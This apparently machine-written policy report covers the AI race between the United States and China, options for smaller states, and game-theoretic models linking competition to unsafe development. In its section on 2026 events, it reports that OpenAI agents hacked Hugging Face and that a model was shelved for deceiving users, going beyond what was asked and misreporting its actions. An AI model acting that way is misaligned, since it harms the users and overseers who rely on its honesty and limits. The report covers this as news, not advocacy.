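# The AI arms race and the search for allies among smaller states

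## The AI race and who is in it

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most of the *frontier models*, which are among the most capable at a given time, and those two countries are the *leading powers* of the race. Every other country is a *smaller state*, however rich or populous. A *middle power* is a smaller state with enough money, talent or industry to affect outcomes, such as Canada, France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates. Smaller states increasingly run their economies and public services on AI that they do not control. In June 2026, for instance, the American government made one company temporarily withdraw two of its models. Smaller states have had to decide whether to deal with this dependence alone or look for partners.

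In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does. Britain and Germany did this with warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union did it with nuclear missiles during the Cold War. In 1979 the scholar Michael Wallace defined an arms race more strictly as two or more states of roughly comparable strength raising their military spending abnormally fast, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace took 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal growth. In an arms race the rate passes 10% and can reach 25%.

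In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre found that military AI fell well short of this definition. One outside estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget of just over $700 billion. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly on things other than weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre considered closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile.

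Spending has grown a great deal since then. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. That is about as much as the whole Pentagon spent in Scharre's example. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put expected spending by American companies at just over $300 billion for 2025, so the figure has roughly doubled in a year. This growth is far above Wallace's threshold. It still isn't military spending, and the companies are after profit, as an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses. But the line between civilian and military use is blurry, since armed forces can adopt the same models that companies sell to everyone else.

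Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the better term. Robert Jervis used it in 1978 for situations in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The others respond, and everyone may end up worse off even if no one wanted a fight. A smaller state can lose out even if it has no quarrel with either leading power, because both pull further ahead of it as they respond to each other.

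### Is there a finish line?

The American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The space race had a clear finish line, landing on the Moon, while the one usually proposed for AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how a race to AGI would affect international stability. Beyond AGI lies *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that reached superintelligence well before the rest might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other actor and so end the race.

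In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that there is an AI race. They argue mainly that knowledge leaks to competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. A company that advances faster may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips have lasted for decades, which they attribute to the factories, capital and hands-on know-how those fields require.

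The hard case for them is recursive self-improvement, where AI gets good enough at AI research to improve itself and a small lead compounds. They reply that returns will probably diminish and that hardware and electricity will become the bottleneck, which gives competitors time to catch up. But the American lead is largest in hardware, so a hardware bottleneck could just as well preserve it. Leaked knowledge is also useful only to those with the chips to act on it, and most smaller states, unlike DeepSeek, don't have them.

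The two leading powers may not want the same thing. Chan (2026) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool and are not trying to reach AGI. Whether the race has a finish line matters a great deal to smaller states. If it does, a country that arrives a year late may never get the chance to catch up, rather than just losing a year of benefits.

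### Companies, governments and middle powers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, attributes over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to a university working alone. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier" because it also includes models of historical interest and models that researchers cite often. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Other large American developers include Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and other Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance. By country, the United States had 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each.

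The American government's strongest instrument is the *export control*, a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign people or countries. It has used them mainly on chips for China. The Chinese government supports the whole chain from chips to applications, which makes Chinese spending hard to compare with American spending. Brookings cites an estimate of $286 billion in private American AI investment in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China spent nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure alone that year, which lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1.

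No middle power spends on this scale, though several make things that the leaders need. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A step like this, with few suppliers that cannot be quickly replaced, is a *chokepoint*. A country can be linked to a step in the supply chain through companies headquartered there or through activity on its territory, but neither is enough to give its government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but records only one activity on Swiss soil. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and records four on Vietnamese territory.

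In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that middle powers are pursuing different strategies. Some are building national models, some are looking for a chokepoint, and others are trying to adopt AI faster than their neighbours or betting on new kinds of technology. Some advisers want them to pool their resources. Many governments have made no serious move. A common goal is *sovereign AI*, which a state can build, run or change without another state's permission. A state can often do one of these things without being able to do the others.

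### What a frontier model needs

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the parameters a little at a time to improve its outputs. Training a leading model takes tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can last more than 100 days.

The scarcest input is *compute*, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections in which the most expensive training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster of chips used for it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The cost of running a finished model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training one doesn't depend on a country's population. Luxembourg would have to pay as much as the United States to train the same model,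 which is the economic case for sharing the cost.

Smaller states seem better placed on talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. But that count would include someone who left Canada twenty years ago for a job in California, and it doesn't show who would move back. Stanford HAI does find that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, although the country still has more of them than any other.

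Most training data is public, but companies usually don't share the expensive part, which experts write or label by hand. The remaining need is electricity. AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in Stanford HAI's latest count, comparable to New York state's peak demand, so a country with spare power has something to offer even if it has few researchers.

### What an open-weight model gives a state

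A state that cannot train a frontier model can still download an *open-weight model* that is somewhat behind the frontier. The developer of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The state can keep its data at home and adapt the model to its own language or laws, and no foreign company can switch off a copy stored on the state's own machines. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models near the frontier cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model from scratch.

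With open weights, a state can run and change a model, but it does not learn how to build the next one. Developers kept back the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so even a published model usually comes without the full training method. Abecassis and colleagues add that some licences restrict use (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications) and that security agencies may press developers to stop publishing once the models become dangerous enough. Their estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary, from three months for certain capabilities in one passage to more than six months in another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this gap the "frontier premium" and argue that a middle power's strategy should depend on the size of the gap and the speed of progress. If the gap stays small, waiting for the next free model is a reasonable policy.

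### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a list of known clusters of AI chips, put the United States' share of the world's AI compute in May 2025 at 74.5%, followed by China with 14.1%, the European Union with 4.8%, Norway with 1.8% and Japan with 1.4%. The figures that people quote most often, 75%, 15% and 5%, approximate the first three shares.

Abecassis and colleagues also give a count for October 2025 in *H100 equivalents*. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 units. The United States had 1,079,000 units and China had 231,000. The other G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had 79,000 combined, less than a thirteenth of the American figure.

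These numbers are much too low as totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's list, estimates that the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute. Coverage is also uneven. The list includes less than 4% of Google's own chips, about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, and almost none of the chips Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch AI warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more, as much as the EU's entire share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents.

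Newer counts rely on chip sales and customs records. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the US share of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead, and attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, more than four times the earlier count of 1,079,000 for the whole United States.

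The count by owner leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute and nearly three times the 231,000 in the earlier count. The United States has a solid lead by every method, but China's share is uncertain by a factor of about two.

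Those who use AI chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Chinese companies rent some abroad. A smaller state without a single large cluster can also rent, for as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it. Figures for each country's share of computing power also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so a country that only keeps what it has will see its share shrink fast.

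### Three tests for seeking allies

Governments sign a great many statements about AI cooperation, and buying AI from abroad is ordinary trade. To count as having sought allies to keep pace, a government should meet three tests:

1. It signed a commitment with a foreign partner, in a text that obliges it to do something.
2. It actually pooled resources. Money, chips, staff, data or electricity went into common use, and an announcement that they will do so is not enough.
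3. It stated an aim of reaching the frontier, or of tracking it from a short distance behind.

A government can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might sign a declaration on supply chains and never share a chip, or provide land and power for a joint data centre because it wants the jobs. The stated aim has to be the government's own, since outside advisers disagree about what it should be. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to "reach and then track" the frontier together, while Brookings advises them to protect their freedom of choice rather than try to match the leaders. A large, well-funded partnership on the Brookings model could therefore fail the third test even if it achieved its own aims.

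Secret cooperation is a problem for all three, because a government that hides a programme will usually also hide the agreement and the aim. In such cases, a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no cooperation took place.

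## How competition lowers safety: the race model

A group of smaller states that reached the frontier together would add a competitor to the race. If they joined a leading power instead, they would strengthen an existing one. Either move could change how carefully everyone else builds AI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a simple version of this problem, in which teams of any kind, including companies and states, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

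### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of n teams has a capability c (its talent, money and other resources) and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for every team.

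A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity covers anything that makes losing worse for the team, such as lost markets or fear of domination, so even polite trading partners can have a good deal of it.

Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster, but each can improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

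### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − Δ, the chance that its AI is safe.
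- It can accept defeat, which gives it (1 − e)s.

Undercutting brings no gain as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it picks s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

In one example, the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8 rather than the 0.5 it gets from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. The runner-up never overtakes, but because it is close behind, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead.

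To get an average over many possible races, let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let e be at most 1. The chance that the lead exceeds some value t is then (1 − t)^n. Integrating this from 0 to e and dividing by e gives the leader's average safety level, and subtracting that from 1 gives

chance of disaster = 1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n+1)].

Armstrong and colleagues let capability range up to any maximum µ, and their formula becomes this one when µ is 1. With e = 0.5, it gives 1 − 0.875/1.5, or 42%, for two teams and 1 − 0.9375/2, or 53%, for three.

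| Number of teams | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 39% | 61% | 80% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 83% |

The directions of these effects are more informative than the levels, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety in the same units. A higher µ makes skill matter more relative to skimping on safety, and doubling µ lowers the risk exactly as much as halving e. The race also leaves the teams themselves worse off. With two teams and e = 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.44, compared with 0.75 if both took full precautions.

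### What an alliance does to the risk

Only the gap between the top two teams matters, so the effect of a new competitor depends on where it stands. Suppose the leader is at 0.9, the runner-up is at 0.7, and enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. A coalition of smaller states that enters at 0.6 doesn't change that chance, but one that enters at 0.85 shrinks the lead to 0.05 and raises the chance to 90%. Abecassis and colleagues want a coalition that tracks the frontier from a short distance behind, which would raise the risk in the same way.

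A smaller state that joins an existing competitor can lower or raise the chance of disaster. If its chips and researchers add 0.1 to the leader's capability, the lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If they go to the runner-up instead, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But an alliance with the leader may also make the runner-up more afraid of losing. If the runner-up's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would be 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, erasing the whole gain in safety.

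Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A merger between the leader and the runner-up helps because it removes the leader's nearest rival. The benefit is less clear when teams further back merge. If two teams with a capability of 0.6 pool their resources and reach 0.85, the race has one fewer team but is more dangerous.

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every competitor to donate part of its profits if it wins. This makes losing less bad, which lowers effective enmity. In the best case, where competitors value the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize cuts enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. With two teams, the chance of disaster then drops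 from 42% to 23%. Smaller states could push for such an agreement without building a frontier model.

A new entrant might also be harmless if its rivals trusted it never to cut corners, because the leader would then not have to fear being undercut by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result using a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. More firms make the race riskier, but a cautious public entrant can sometimes help. According to a University of Chicago article on that research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a public project that puts safety first could lead private competitors to be more cautious too. But rivals would have to believe the entrant's promise to put safety first, and a coalition that had spent billions to catch up would be under pressure to break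 it.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If a team doesn't know its own capability, giving up a small amount of safety x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The added risk also lowers its expected payoff by x/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two such teams choose full safety, while three run a 33% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 56% with two teams and 63% with three, compared with 42% and 53% when everything is public.

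In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether private knowledge is safer than public knowledge depends on the other parameters. When each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the big risks, but they are unlikely to win if capability varies a lot. Any close race is dangerous if all capabilities are public, however capable the teams are. Private knowledge therefore becomes safer than public knowledge as capability becomes more important.

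*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies similar reasoning to states and finds that revealing capabilities gives states less reason to compete if they turn out to be far apart, but more if they turn out to be close. AI companies publish test scores for most of their models, so today's race is probably closest to the case where capabilities are public. More secrecy might calm a close race, but as Armstrong and colleagues note, it also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

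### A race of many rounds

In that model, teams pick a safety level once. Real developers choose again with every new system and can watch what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore models a race with many rounds, where each player acts either safely or unsafely in each round. Every round brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish wins a large prize. Safety precautions slightly reduce a player's payoff, while unsafe players skip them and move v times as fast, with v set to 1.5 in the main examples. A player who is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one who is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

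Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, where players in a population tend to copy those who earn more rather than calculate an equilibrium. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

If the prize is large and near, unsafe players who race each other finish v times as fast as safe players would, and keep their gains with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off if all play safe when v(1 − p) is below 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/v. Safe behaviour needs a higher p to spread, because unsafe players beat safe ones. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it on average against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes over the two races. A safe player wins half a prize on average against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Before accounting for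 speed and risk, unsafe players thus earn three times as much, so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development leaves the players better off, and they choose it. Above 78%, they develop safely without regulation. Between the two, they drift into unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off, and Han and colleagues find that regulation helps only in this range. The thresholds stay the same when the racers share the damage from a setback. But welfare here means the players' own earnings, so it leaves out accidental harm to countries outside the race. For those countries, the case for regulation could begin well below 33%.

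The length of the race strongly affects which players do better. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players take over when the prize is near, while safe players do better when it is so far off that the benefits of each round outweigh the prize. If this is right, a widespread belief that AGI is only a year or two away would itself make developers less careful.

### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a two-player version of the race online for money. Each player acted as a company and in each round chose Safe, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had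 a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of no more than 10%. Players in every group therefore had a strong temptation to be slightly less safe than their opponents.

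From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Its higher rate may not come from the lower risk, because its members also differed in other ways (67 of 97 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group), and the difference in rates was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict Unsafe choices.

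The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had done so. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated association was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance and don't present them as proof of cause and effect.

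The experiment also didn't test how people behave when a rival's accident would ruin them too, because losers kept their earnings whatever happened to the winner.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in this game, with the same payoffs and three risk levels. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

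The models reacted to risk very differently, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% Unsafe at the lowest risk level to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 was almost always Unsafe at the lowest level and almost never at the highest. The human players differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed with group size, so the results hardly test whether Unsafe choices increase with the number of competitors, as one might expect.

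Language models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. A government that used language models to simulate an AI race could therefore get almost any answer it liked by changing the prompt.

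### One prize, one winner, and safety that costs speed

In the original model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, even if it is only a day ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Finishing early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee it the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning. The labs still race, and with three of them the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. When two labs race, the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%.

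Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the contest to match, so they are inputs to the model. Comparing cases within the model is more informative. If arriving early matters half as much, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Racing therefore doesn't require a winner-takes-all prize, but a less decisive contest is much safer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing may not even be in a state's interest, since the gains from winning may be smaller than people think and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

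The harm from a disaster matters as much as the benefit of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and lets the cost of losing control of AI exceed the benefit of a safe win. If the benefit is 1 and the cost is C, this amounts to an enmity of 1/(1 + C) in a winner-takes-all race. If a state considers disaster three times as bad as winning is good, its enmity is 0.25, which puts the two-team race at 23% in the table above. The paper finds that a high enough C makes pausing the better choice for both states, and that the pressure to race is greatest when they are nearly level. At lower costs the states may face a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, where each would pause if it were sure the other would too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026)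 models two firms that can change speed at any moment, and finds that a low enough hazard rules out lasting joint restraint.

The assumption that safety always slows development is open to doubt. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one reader objected that developers need some safety to make AI effective in the real world. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, so companies have commercial reasons to fix it. The race model applies only to precautions that slow a developer down without improving what it sells, such as delaying a release for months of extra testing.

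In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The drop is smaller than one might hope because the labs respond to the lower danger by moving faster, putting 75% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. This can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, because firms have room for both speed and safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous when there are many. By that logic, smaller states would do better to fund one joint project generously than to start several poorly funded ones.

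## Competition between AI companies

Models of AI races usually assume that greater safety slows development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring what the company's strongest models do with their tools takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them. It also reports that stricter security on the company's research computers brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

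The leading AI companies are so close that a few weeks of extra testing can decide which of them has the best model on sale. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a "breakneck" pace at OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra and two sister models in September 2026 and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, a combination of many tests. That was five points above GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

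Investors and staff add to the pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes a potential market of $30 trillion. Researchers can leave for a competitor that moves faster or pays more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

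### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the policy the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks are voluntary, and the two best known now contain rules that depend on what competitors do.

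OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the one in use.

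Anthropic changed its policy more deeply. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped this unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to a statement cited by Firstpost. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

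The current version makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and will delay until it does.
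- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

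No company's promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. OpenAI's rules are strict by default but can loosen if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic's are flexible and become stricter if competitors are careful or far behind. Under both sets of rules, one reckless company can lower the standard that the others are committed to.

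### Holding back in 2026

Companies have sometimes slowed down without assurance that others would follow. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that a model called Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Political pressure may also have contributed. Just over a week earlier, TechSpot notes, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down.

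On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Gangwar writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

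OpenAI gave up a more capable model while its competitors were close behind or ahead, which a simple theory of the race would not predict. But the model's faults made it a worse product anyway, and OpenAI lost little because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The August pause is somewhat better evidence against that theory, because it slowed training itself.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other AI leaders joined the call within two days. Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does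 not mean stopping, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala).

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

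In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's own proposal of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they don't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

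Anthropic released its record-setting Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. The release is consistent with the essay, which predicted that progress would still seem fast, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is pacing itself or racing.

### When two firms can slow down together

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh took up Amodei's proposal the same month in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They ask under what conditions two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government forcing them to.

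At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them caused it.

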